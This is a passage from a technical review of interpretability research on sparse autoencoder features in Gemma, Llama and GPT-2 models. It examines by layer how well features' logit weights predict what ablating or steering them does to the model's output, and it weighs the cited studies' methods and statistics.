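The entropy test is much stricter in Gemma than in Llama. A feature that promotes only ten tokens, all equally, has an entropy of ln 10, or 2.3, which is too high to pass in either Gemma model but low enough to pass in Llama. The partition features that Bloom and Lin described, which raise the scores of a large part of the vocabulary, would probably fail in all three models.

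### Cut-offs from a single layer

None of the three scores has a gap that separates readable features from the rest, so Liu and Deng had to choose cutoffs. For the logit weights, they used the median of each score at the layer two thirds of the way through each model, then applied the same three cutoffs to every other layer.

Averaged over all layers, 24.0% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests. These rates don't show that about a quarter of Gemma's features have readable logit weights, because they depend on where the cut-offs are set. By construction, half of the features in the chosen layer pass each test, so no more than half can pass all three. In Gemma-2-9B, the average correlation between the tests ranged from 0.53 to 0.69 across layers. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution with correlations in that range, 26% to 31% of the features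 in the chosen layer would pass all three tests, however readable they were. With cut-offs at the 25th percentile, the average for Gemma-2-9B is 50.5%, and at the 75th it is 10.0%.

The rates are still useful for comparing layers within a model. When Liu and Deng varied the cut-offs over this range, the ranking of the layers hardly changed. Its correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.95 for the logit weights.

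Liu and Deng also checked the tests against a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave it only a feature's top five tokens and prompted it to classify whether the tokens express one coherent meaning. For each model and projection, they chose eight layers and used 1,000 features per layer that had passed all three tests and 1,000 that had failed all three. They measured the agreement between the tests and Llama's answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With equal numbers of passes and fails, chance agreement is 50%, so the 91% agreement on Gemma-2-9B's logit weights gives a kappa of 0.82. The mean kappa over the three models and two projections was 0.83.

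This is high, but the comparison left out every feature that passed only one or two tests, and those should be the hardest to classify. Under the same normal distribution, about 28% of the features in the chosen layer would pass every test, 28% would fail every test, and about 43% would fall in between. For Gemma-2-9B's logit weights, the judge accepted 95% of the passing lists and 14% of the failing ones. At those rates, about 31% of all the lists would be coherent if none of the unjudged lists were, and about 74% if all of them were.

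### Early, middle and late layers

In both Gemma models, the pass rate for logit weights is high in the first layers, falls through the middle and rises again towards the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the pass rate is close to zero in the first layers and climbs steadily to over 50% at the last one.

The input scores give a similar U-shape in Gemma, with averages of 24.7% and 25.2%. In Llama, they show the reverse of the pattern for logit weights. The pass rate starts very high, falls quickly and is negligible after the first third of the model. The two curves cross at layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features pass by either measure.

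The entropy test is less informative for the input scores, which aren't rescaled and so are small enough to make the softmax almost uniform. The cut-off for Gemma-2-2B is 4.6048, and the maximum possible entropy is 4.6052. The test can still rank features by how widely their scores spread, but whether a feature passes depends on tiny differences. The ranking of layers was also less stable when Liu and Deng varied these cut-offs, and the lowest correlation was 0.72. Llama's drop from very high to negligible is too large for this to explain, but finer details of the input curves are less reliable.

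Liu and Deng don't report how many random directions would pass their tests, and even a random direction can have a themed list of top tokens. But if almost no features in Llama's early layers pass, few directions can be passing by accident in that model. There is no similar check for Gemma, where no layer has a pass rate near zero.

### The same matrix at both ends

Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to their embeddings. Gemma-2 has tied embeddings, meaning that it uses the same vector to read in a token and to score that token at the output. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices for input and output.

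An early feature that detects the word "primary", for example, reads from a residual stream that still consists largely of the current token's embedding, so the feature's directions are likely to lie close to the embedding of "primary". If the embedding and unembedding matrices are tied, the model uses that same vector to score "primary" as the next token. The feature's top logit weights will then be for "primary" and its variants, even if the model has no reason to write the word twice. With separate matrices, the feature may detect the word just as well, but its logit weights needn't have any pattern.

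On this explanation, the readable logit weights in Gemma's early layers reflect what the model has just read, but are easy to mistake for predictions. The scores that Arad and colleagues calculated for 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma models fit it well. In the first half of both models, the tokens that activated a feature were often among its top logit weights, but forcing the feature to a high activation hardly raised the probability of those top tokens. In the last third, the pattern was reversed. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both measures.

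An early feature's top tokens by logit weight sometimes include words that often come next, ranked a little below the word the feature detects. One feature at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B has "have", "has" and "had" near the top, and "been" is also among its top 20 tokens. When Arad and colleagues amplified this feature, the model wrote "I believe the answer been found so far". The highest-ranked tokens match the word the feature detects, but amplifying the feature adds a word that often follows it.

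Tied embeddings are a convincing explanation for the left side of the U, but the evidence comes from only two families of models, which also differ in other ways. The Llama autoencoder has 32,768 features, twice as many as the one for Gemma-2-9B. A feature's encoder and decoder directions are also more similar in Gemma, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, though this falls to about 0.55 in the early layers. In Llama it is much lower throughout. If the two directions are nearly the same and the embeddings are tied, the input and output scores must be similar. A cleaner test would be to train two versions of one model, with and without tied embeddings, and compare autoencoders of the same design.

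### What happens when one removes a readable feature

Readable logit weights could still have little to do with the model's output, so Liu and Deng also ran an ablation test. They drew 100 readable features from each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in the second half of Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the text that activates it most strongly and cut it off at the token where the activation peaks. They then set the feature to zero and measured how much the logit of its top token changed.

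For comparison, they removed a feature from the same layer that had failed all three tests, had a decoder direction of nearly the same length, and was active at the same position. They couldn't find a match for every feature, so the number of pairs per layer ranges from 51 to 99. The readable feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The table shows half of the layers tested:

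| Model and layer | Median change in logit, readable feature | Median change in logit, matched feature | Pairs in which the readable feature had the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 5 | 1.36 | 0.04 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 10 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 30 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 40 | 7.13 | 0.03 | 100% |
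| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 1.21 | 0.11 | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 24 | 3.74 | 0.10 | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 30 | 4.64 | 0.09 | 88% |

Changing a token's logit by 0.82 multiplies or divides its odds by 2.3, and changing it by 7.13 multiplies or divides them by more than a thousand. The effect is largest near the output, where few layers remain that could alter it.

The comparison favours the readable features in two ways. First, Liu and Deng measured both changes at the readable feature's top token. The matched feature has no particular connection to that token, so its effect there should be small, and it might have a much larger effect on the tokens at the top of its own list. Second, they matched the lengths of the decoder directions but not the activations, and the size of a feature's contribution depends on both. The readable feature was at its peak while the matched feature just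 happened to be active, so part of the gap is probably due to the choice of text.

Liu and Deng also measured how much the probabilities of all tokens changed, which avoids the first of these problems. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if two distributions are identical. The median was between 0.016 and 0.38 for readable features and no higher than 0.005 for the matched ones. This suggests that the readable features have larger effects overall, but the difference in activations could explain some of this result too.

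The published changes are also absolute values, so a rise and a fall count the same. If the logit weights are a good guide, removing the feature should lower its top token's logit. Liu and Deng don't report how often this happened. They have shown that readable features are strongly connected to their top tokens, but not that the features promote those tokens.

The result for layer 5 is compatible with Arad and colleagues' finding that early features hardly raise the probability of their top tokens, because a large change in a logit can make almost no difference to a probability. If a token has a probability of one in a million, as "primary" might have directly after "primary", raising its logit by 1.36 brings it to about four in a million.

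### Features that steer attention

Many features in the middle layers have no readable logit weights, even with generous cut-offs. Liu and Deng tested whether these features instead affect attention in the next layer.

An attention layer has several heads, each with its own query and key matrices. In each head, every position has a query vector and a key vector, and a position takes most of its information from the positions whose keys best match its query. A feature active at a position changes both of that position's vectors. To measure this effect without running any text, Liu and Deng multiplied each feature's decoder direction by the next layer's query and key matrices. They then calculated how well every feature's query matches every feature's key, and applied the softmax to find the share of attention each key would get.

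A feature is a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten best-matching keys receive more than 95% of its attention. A feature is a key hub if, in at least one head, the ten queries that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

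These percentages depend on the definitions, like the pass rates for readable features. With a threshold of 25% instead of 95%, 28.8% of Llama's features would be query specialists. The calculation also compares each feature against the whole dictionary, although only a small part of the dictionary's features are active at once in real text. Liu and Deng suggest this is one reason for Llama's lower figures, since its dictionary is larger.

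Removing these features does change the model's attention. Liu and Deng again used matched pairs, with 89 to 100 pairs per layer. Removing a query specialist changed the distribution of attention more than removing the matched feature in 93% to 100% of pairs, and the median ratio between the two effects was at least 43 in every layer tested. Removing a key hub had the larger effect in 88% to 98% of pairs, with a median ratio of at least 9. The median change in the attention a hub receives is only around 0.1 percentage points, but this is an average over all later positions in the text, and the hub may be irrelevant to most of them. The activations weren't matched in this test either.

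Liu and Deng conclude that attention effects peak in the middle layers, where readable logit weights are rarest in Gemma. Part of their evidence for the peak is weak. They averaged each feature's matching scores over all keys, and the averages were negative in Gemma's early and late layers and strongly positive in between. But adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output, so the average by itself has no effect on where attention goes. They use this fact to explain why Llama's averages are almost all negative, and it applies to Gemma's as well.

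Their direct comparison of readable and unreadable features is more useful. They added up each feature's ten highest matching scores in every head. In Gemma, features without readable logit weights had higher totals in most layers, though the two groups overlapped a lot. The same was true in Llama's later layers, but in its early layers, features with readable *input* scores could have higher totals than the rest, perhaps because later positions often need to look up which token the model has just processed. So there is no general trade-off between being readable and steering attention. But a feature whose top tokens seem unrelated may be steering attention in the next layer, and its logit weights would not show this.

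### Other measurements by layer

The dip in the middle also appears with transcoders, the kind of dictionary that Turner and colleagues used for their tiny model. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) looked for tokens with unusually strong weight connections to a feature, either directly or through features in earlier layers. They kept only the tokens that activated the feature when the model processed them. This gave a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama and partly recovered in later layers, but GPT-2 had no such dip.

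These figures are for the tokens that activate a feature, so they can't be compared directly with Liu and Deng's pass rates for logit weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues treated promoted tokens as an optional addition because the tokens might be noisy and couldn't be validated. They were right to be cautious. In GPT-2, they counted a token as promoted if its logit weight was more than four standard deviations from the average. With 50,257 tokens and normally distributed weights, one or two would be that far above the average by chance.

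Golimblevskaia and colleagues' findings in individual layers help explain the dip. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B was the hardest to describe from its weights, because most of its features fire only in very specific contexts. At layer 21, features often connect a token to what usually follows it, as in "apologize for". One feature there fires on the word "on" and certain verbs, and it mainly makes the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on". When the researchers traced which features contributed to 15 newly generated tokens, features from early layers rarely contributed directly, and when they did, usually only to the first token.

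*From Input to Output* reports a similar trend for explanations written by a language model. Before refinement, the explanations' scores for capturing a feature's effect on the output were 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24. At layer 12, an explanation of what a feature does could be coherent even though the feature affected output tokens only indirectly. These scores depend on the quality of the explanations as well as on the features, so they are only indirect evidence about logit weights.

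Features specific to one language tend to have more readable top tokens in deeper layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) describes multiplying such features by the unembedding at different depths. In shallow layers, the top tokens were generic or came from a mixture of languages. In deeper layers, the features increasingly promoted coherent vocabulary from their own language. The evidence consists of example lists, so we can't tell how many features follow this pattern.

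Researchers who trace how features interact within a model have started naming some late features after the output they produce. For instance, a feature that makes the model write "Austin" might be labelled "say Austin". According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, a new labelling method that also uses a feature's top logits is better at identifying these "say" features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, introduced the method alongside a circuit-tracing tool it developed with Anthropic.

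Anthropic's circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, which complicate comparisons by depth. A feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, with a different decoder direction for each. Its logit weights are the sum of the contributions from all these directions. An early feature could therefore have readable logit weights simply because it also writes to the last few layers, so the layer where a feature reads is not a good guide to how far it is from the output.

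## How well do logit weights predict what a feature does to the model's text?

Logit weights describe only one of the many routes from a feature to a deep model's output. To see how much the other routes matter, researchers force a feature to a high activation and compare the model's resulting predictions or text with the tokens that have the feature's highest logit weights. The match is much better for features near the output than for those in the first half of the network, but even near the output it is far from complete.

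### Direct and total effects

Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, give a formula for the total effect in which the logit weights are one term. For a small change in the feature's activation, the change in the logits per unit of activation is

**d** · (I + J₁) · (I + J₂) · … · (I + Jₙ) · W_U

Here **d** is the decoder direction and W_U is the unembedding. Each attention or MLP layer above the feature has one bracket. J is a matrix that converts a small change in that layer's input into the resulting change in its output. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged and represents the residual stream carrying the feature past the layer.

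Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route to the output. Taking I from every bracket gives **d** · W_U, the logit weights. The other terms each pass through at least one later layer, and they add up to the indirect effect. A feature with 30 attention layers and 30 MLP layers above it has 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) routes to the output, one of which is direct.

The routes can cancel each other out. Suppose a feature directly raises a token's logit by 1. The next layer adds 0.5 for each unit it receives, and the layer after that subtracts 0.8 for each unit. The direct route contributes 1, the routes through a single layer contribute 0.5 and −0.8, and the route through both layers contributes 0.5 × −0.8 = −0.4, for a total effect of 0.3. An estimate based on the logit weights would be correct for the direct effect but more than three times the total effect.

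The formula holds only for small changes, because the later layers aren't linear, but ablation and steering make large ones. Ablation gives the average effect between zero and the feature's normal activation, while steering gives the average between the normal activation and a much higher one. If a later layer reacts only above some threshold, steering may trigger it when ablation doesn't. The total effect therefore has no single value, and the result of any test of logit weights depends partly on the intervention used.

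Earlier interventions don't show whether a feature's whole list of top tokens predicts what a deep model writes. Liu and Deng's ablations tracked only each feature's top token, and Bricken and colleagues held features at fixed values in a model with no later layers.

### Descriptions from inputs, logit weights and measured changes

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested this by turning the lists into short descriptions. They compared descriptions that a language model had written from three kinds of evidence:

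- MaxAct uses the texts that activate the feature most strongly.
- VocabProj uses the 50 tokens with the highest logit weights and the 50 with the lowest.
- TokenChange uses the tokens whose logits change most, on average, when the researchers force the feature to a high activation in 32 random pieces of text.

VocabProj captures a feature's direct effect with only a matrix multiplication, while TokenChange requires running the model but captures the total effect, at least in the sampled texts.

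The researchers drew 40 random features per layer from each of several autoencoders, some for the residual stream and some for MLP layers. This gave them 4,160 features from Gemma-2-2B, 2,560 from Llama-3.1-8B and 2,880 from GPT-2 small. They also took 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained to follow instructions.

Each description then went through two tests. In the input test, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro used only the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average peak activation was higher on the first five.

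In the output test, the researchers held the feature at four increasing strengths while the model continued three open-ended prompts, such as "I think". They did the same with two other features chosen at random. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then picked which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Because features differ greatly in their natural activations, the researchers kept the comparison fair by choosing strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions by fixed amounts.

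The table shows results from two of the experiments. The margins of error are about two percentage points.

| Evidence for the description | Output test, residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B | Input test, neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Activating texts (MaxAct) | 49.2% | 85.6% |
| Logit weights (VocabProj) | 56.5% | 71.2% |
| Measured logit changes (TokenChange) | 54.9% | 74% |

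The pattern was similar for the other models and types of feature. Descriptions from activating texts did better on the input test, and descriptions from logit weights or measured changes did better on the output test. The gaps were often large, and the widest were 15 to 30 points.

The output scores are less impressive after allowing for guessing. If GPT-4o mini either recognised the right set of texts or picked one at random, a score of 56.5% means it recognised the right set for about 35% of the features. For MaxAct, the figure is 24%. So logit weights were the better guide to the model's text, but for roughly two thirds of the features the description didn't help GPT-4o mini find the right texts. Some of these failures have causes other than the logit weights. The description may have been a poor summary of the tokens, or the steered text may have been hard to recognise. Gur-Arieh and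 colleagues call the test fairly noisy, but it was also lenient, because a description only had to fit the right texts better than it fitted those from two unrelated features.

TokenChange scored slightly lower than VocabProj, even though it includes the effects of later layers, but the difference is within the margin of error. This doesn't show that the later layers hardly matter, because TokenChange used the top and bottom 20 tokens instead of 50 and averaged the changes over random text unrelated to the test prompts. Descriptions from logit weights did worse on the output test in early layers and gradually improved with depth, which is not visible in the overall score.

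An irrelevant description of a neuron would pass the input test about half the time, because a neuron's average activations on two sets of sentences are almost never exactly equal. This may be why the neurons' scores seem high even though logit weights leave out what activates a neuron. An irrelevant description would do worse for autoencoder features, because a feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails the test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a pass-or-fail test may oversimplify how features behave, since a tiny difference in activation counts as much as a large one.

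Combining the evidence worked best in nearly every case. For the residual-stream features in Gemma, descriptions based on both activating texts and logit weights scored 66.9% on the input test, about ten points more than those based on activating texts alone. This gain is surprising because logit weights don't show what activates a feature. One reason may be that text tends to stay on the same subject, so the tokens a feature promotes are a clue to the text before them. Another possible reason, suggested by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, is that a longer description gives Gemini more chances to include a word that activates the feature.

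The best combinations scored about 66% on the output test for residual-stream features, but only 45% to 50% for MLP features. The researchers suggest that MLP features may be harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually.

### What the logit weights add

Looking at both what a feature responds to and what it promotes helps because the two can be quite different. One feature fires mainly on competitive business and financial text and promotes "war". Someone who saw only the inputs would expect the feature to make the model write about business, and someone who saw only the promoted tokens might expect it to fire on military history. Together, the inputs and tokens suggest that the feature helps the model predict "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

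Another feature, from an MLP layer of Gemma-2-2B, fires on words such as "Inauguration", "Election" and "funeral". Its top tokens include "week", "day" and "year". The blog version of *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* explains that the feature connects events to times, as in "election year" and "inauguration day".

Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand to find out how common such cases are. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the features. For 23%, they covered different aspects that made sense together, as with the feature for events and times. For another 23%, the logit weights suggested a broader version of the concept in the activating texts, and for the remaining 13% there was no clear relation.

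The two descriptions matched for fewer than half of the 100 features, even though these were some of the better-described features, with descriptions that passed both tests. But a mismatch doesn't always mean that a feature's inputs and outputs are unrelated. In one of the unrelated pairs, the MaxAct description mentions notable locations, organisations or events, while the VocabProj description mentions self-reflection, purpose and generalisation. Both are so vague that the language model may have failed to find the right theme.

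The tokens also helped find text that activates features thought to be dead. Up to 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 autoencoders had never fired on the text in Neuronpedia's database. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 of these dead features and used the VocabProj and TokenChange results to write 1,600 prompts for each. Gemini wrote 150 of the prompts from the descriptions, and the other 1,450 were random combinations of the tokens. Of the sampled features, 62% in the residual stream and 9.1% in MLP layers fired on at least one prompt. Prompts with a single token after the marker that opens a text produced 73% of the successes.

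This shows that many dead features fire on text that the original sample lacked. It is less clear how much the logit weights helped to find that text. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some would probably succeed by chance, and estimating how often would require testing the same number of prompts made of random tokens. Gemma-2 also has tied embeddings, so the top tokens of a feature in an early layer are often the tokens it detects. In those layers, finding an activating input among the top tokens is weak evidence about what the feature does to the output.

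### Choosing features to steer

A written description can lose information that was in the token list. Arad and colleagues' output score avoids this by checking the tokens themselves. After forcing the feature on, they take whichever of its 20 top tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions and calculate

*p* × (1 − rank / vocabulary size)

where *p* is that token's probability. The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without the intervention. For a token near the top of the ranking, the expression in brackets is almost exactly 1. The score is therefore close to the probability of the single most likely token on the list, and one token is enough for a high score.

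Arad and colleagues use a strong intervention, adding ten times the activation of the most active feature at that point in the text. Yet about 60% of the features in their sample scored below 0.01, so all 20 tokens usually still had a probability of around 1% or less. These low scores are concentrated in the first two thirds of the network. They are the clearest sign that a feature's top tokens often don't predict its total effect.

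Arad and colleagues then tested whether the output score predicts a feature's effect on longer passages. The model continued 50 openings for up to 20 tokens each, and they counted how often the feature's top tokens appeared. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 per passage for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of features at random gave no significant improvement. Depth explains only part of the gain, because the same cutoff still raised the average from about 0.8 to between 1.1 and 1.4 among features from the later layers alone.

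These results are partly circular because the output score and the count are both based on the same 20 tokens. A feature that reliably changes the text in some other way fails both. For example, the feature for "primary" that makes the model write "school" has a strong and easily described effect, but neither measure captures it.

AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, is a fairer test because it starts from a separate label for each concept. A language model rates whether the steered text includes the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions, and the final score combines the three ratings. The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B.

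| Features used for steering | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All features, as AxBench's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All features, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Only features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to the scores reported in AxBench. Compared with their own run without selection, the score rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. They suggest that their higher starting point may be due to different instructions or to unstable ratings by the language model. Selection also removes the concepts whose features score low, and these may be the hardest to steer towards. Still, the results show that checking the top tokens against a single prediction is a useful way to find features that work for steering. Asking for the concept in a prompt did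 much better, with scores of 1.075 and 1.072.

In Arad and colleagues' scatter plot of input and output scores, most features lie close to one of the two axes. Few features score high on both, and the paper doesn't give a percentage for them. Reading only the first few tokens in a feature's list can mislead, because the exceptions often behave like the early feature that has "have" at the top of its list and makes the model write "been". One feature at layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B has forms of "contact" at the top of its list and "lenses" further down. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote "lenses" repeatedly. Another feature, at layer 20, has "missions" at the top, but amplifying it makes the model write "statement".

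To test whether this pattern was general, they measured how much more often than chance a feature's top token appears with the tokens the model generates. The association was stronger for features with high input scores, which fits these examples. However, they checked only 100 to 200 token pairs per model.

### Following a feature through the later layers

If top tokens fail to predict a feature's effect because of the later layers, including those layers in the calculation should help. Lee and colleagues do this by evaluating the whole formula for the total effect instead of keeping only **d** · W_U. They calculate the J matrices' effects on about 33,000 tokens of ordinary text, then rank the vocabulary by the result. The calculation takes one pass through the later layers for each feature and position. A second version starts from the encoder direction and works back through the earlier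 layers to find the input tokens that would most increase the feature's activation.

They tested the lists by steering. For each feature, they forced the feature on in 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose furthest in the model's ranking. The overlap scores in the next table give the percentage of these tokens that were also in each method's top 25. For the readability scores, GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, rated from 0 to 10 how many of the tokens fit one theme.

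| Model | Overlap, logit weights | Overlap, measured logit changes | Overlap, Query Lens | Readability, logit weights | Readability, Query Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6% | 12.7% | 15.2% | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1% | 9.7% | 10.6% | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 5.1 | 7.0 |

On average, the 25 tokens with the highest logit weights include only two or three of the 25 tokens that steering promotes most. This is far better than chance, since two random lists of 25 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary would overlap by about 0.05%, but it is still a poor prediction. Query Lens raises the overlap by at most about one token.

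Later layers can't fully explain the low overlap. The column for measured logit changes comes from Lee and colleagues' version of TokenChange, with the feature held at an activation of 10. This method measures the feature's total effect, including effects through later layers, but on different text. It does little better than logit weights in three of the four models.

The way Lee and colleagues define the target list may also lower the scores. They rank tokens by the change in percentile, and a token that already ranks above 99% of the vocabulary can't rise by more than one percentage point. In GPT-2, this applies to the 500 or so most likely next tokens, so the target list must consist mainly of tokens that were unlikely to begin with. A feature could make a plausible word much more probable, as its logit weights suggest, without improving the score. The scores are therefore better for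 comparing methods than for judging how well any of them predicts the text.

Lee and colleagues compared features from four layers of the 26-layer model Gemma-3-1B, taking 100 from each. They also tried an intermediate method that includes only routes through at most one later attention or MLP layer.

| Layer | Overlap, logit weights | Overlap, at most one later layer | Overlap, all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
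| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 17.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 17.6% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the logit weights predict almost nothing, and adding the indirect routes more than quadruples the overlap. At layer 22, the logit weights alone predict best, because estimating the effect of the few remaining layers adds more noise than information.

The noise arises because the J matrices depend on the text. For features at layer 7, Lee and colleagues report that 89% of the total effect's average squared size comes from variation between contexts. A fixed list of tokens can represent only the other 11%, which is common to all contexts. At layer 22, variation accounts for only 20%. Even a perfect calculation of an early feature's average effect would therefore be a poor guide to what the feature does in a particular sentence.

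### Do unreadable features become readable?

Lee and colleagues say that Query Lens gives coherent lists for features whose logit weights are unreadable. Their evidence is a set of examples and a rise of 0.7 to 1.9 points in the average readability score. They don't report how many features became readable, and we can't work that out from the average. It would rise by one point if every list improved slightly, or if one feature in six went from 3 to 9 and the rest stayed the same.

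A feature at the first layer of GPT-2 small did go from 3 to 9. Its highest logit weights are on a muddled mix of words and fragments, such as "resil", "Hots" and "biologist". With the indirect routes included, the list changes to words such as "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests". For a feature in Gemma-3-1B, an equally muddled list changes to first names such as "Rhonda", "Pablo" and "Martha".

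The paper's food example, which went from 1 to 10, compares two lists derived from the encoder direction, so the food words are inputs that activate the feature, not words it promotes. The method also does best at finding these inputs. In GPT-2 small, it found 39.3% of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature in real text, compared with 7.8% for multiplying the encoder direction by the token vectors directly.

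Other researchers correct for later layers by learning one map for each layer. The tuned lens, for example, is a linear map from the residual stream at a given layer to the model's final prediction, learned from a sample of text. When Lee and colleagues applied it to features, it predicted the effect of steering slightly worse than plain logit weights in all four models. They think this is because the map is trained on whole residual vectors, which combine many active features, and doesn't generalize to the direction of a single feature.

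According to *Sparse Readout Prism*, the Jacobian lens that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 also uses a body of text to estimate a map that transforms an internal vector before the unembedding turns it into token scores. The choice of text can affect which tokens such a lens returns. Query Lens may have the same weakness, so Lee and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with three different samples of text. Of the tokens that appeared in any of a feature's three lists, 89% appeared in all three. The lists are therefore stable, at least when the samples come from the same collection.

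### When direct and total effects disagree

When the two effects disagree, a label based on a feature's top tokens won't reliably describe the model's text. For the "primary" feature, such a label would fit the direct effect but miss "school", the word a reader of the steered text would notice.

A feature can have a coherent effect even if its top tokens make no sense, so dismissing it for that reason is also a mistake. The forestry feature's logit weights look like noise, but its total effect has a recognisable theme. Lee and colleagues' proposed explanation, the subspace channel hypothesis, is that each later layer uses only a small part of a feature's direction, and that different layers use different parts. The part that the unembedding turns into tokens could then be meaningless while another part carries information that a later layer uses.

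The paper tested this in GPT-2 small by predicting how each later layer would respond to a feature, using maps that could pass on only 64 of the direction's 768 dimensions. For features not used to train the maps, these predictions accounted for 57% of the squared size of the responses. So a small part of the direction explains much of the response. Maps to the same later layer also resembled each other much more than maps to different layers. But the paper compares the directions in which the layers respond, so this result doesn't directly show that the layers take in different parts of the feature.

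Different ways of measuring a feature's total effect can also give different results. Lee and colleagues listed the tokens whose logits fell most when they ablated a feature in ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, these lists contained only 5.7% of the tokens that steering promoted, less than half the share found using logit weights. One likely reason is that a feature that fires on one token in 100,000 may never fire in a sample of 33,000 tokens, in which case ablating it changes nothing.

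Even with enough text, ablation and steering measure different effects. Ablating the "war" feature in business articles would show how much it helps the model predict "war" after "trade" or "bidding". Forcing the feature on after "I think" would show what it can make the model write where it is normally inactive. Ablation is therefore more useful for explaining the model's ordinary behaviour, and steering for changing it.

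## Do readable logit weights show that a feature is real?

A feature that predictably changes a model's text must be connected to how the model works, but people who ask whether features are real usually want to know more than that. They may want to know whether the model uses the feature's direction, whether the feature results from training and not only from patterns in the text, whether another autoencoder would find it again, or whether it is one of the basic units the model itself works with. Readable logit weights are good evidence that the model uses the direction and fairly good evidence that the feature results from training. They are much weaker evidence that another autoencoder would find the feature or that it is a basic unit. A feature can be real in all four senses without having readable weights.

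### Does the model use the direction?

An autoencoder could in principle find features that play no part in a model's predictions. The activations it learns from depend on the text as well as on the model. A pattern in the text can therefore remain in the activations, and the autoencoder can learn a feature for it, even if later layers don't use it.

Bricken and colleagues answer this worry by dividing their one-layer model into two parts. The first part, up to and including the neurons, produces the activations used to train the autoencoder. The autoencoder never receives the second part, which consists of the MLP layer's output weights and the unembedding. The researchers argue that if the features still have sensible effects on the output, this "must be a property of the model". This is like testing a statistical model on data held back from its training, except that the researchers held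 back weights.

This is a sound argument that the model uses the direction. The second half of the model turns the Arabic feature into Arabic characters, when it could have turned it into a jumble of tokens. nostalgebraist points out that only one fixed matrix separates the activations from the logits. That makes the test less independent, but the model still had to learn a matrix that gives sensible results.

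The trouble is that the same argument works for directions that nobody would call basic units. Take the average of the neuron activations on Arabic text and subtract their average on all other text. Call the resulting direction **m**, and let M again be the matrix that carries neuron activations to logits, with the scale held fixed. Since M is linear,

**m**M = average logit update on Arabic text − average logit update on other text

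A model that predicts Arabic after Arabic text has to raise the logits of Arabic tokens somewhere. If the MLP layer does some of the raising, the right-hand side is high for those tokens, and **m** has readable logit weights. The MLP layer might instead lower those logits if attention has already raised them too far. The calculation doesn't involve an autoencoder or require the model to treat Arabic as a single thing.

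The one-layer model's dictionary has several features for Arabic script. Besides the two for the first and last tokens of a character, a third fires on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where the main feature does not fire. The direction **m** would blend all of these according to how often and how strongly each one fires. Its top tokens would be pieces of Arabic characters, so a reader would have no reason to suspect a blend. Sensible logit weights therefore show that the second half of the model responds sensibly to a direction, but not that the autoencoder found the right one among the many that would produce such a response.

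The comparisons described so far can't settle whether readable logit weights show that a feature is real, because they use neurons and random directions. The neurons do show that the model can use a direction whose logit weights aren't readable. Every neuron has its own output weights, so the model certainly uses it, yet Claude did little better than chance on most neurons' promoted tokens. Random directions are a weak baseline because they weren't chosen to separate any kinds of text.

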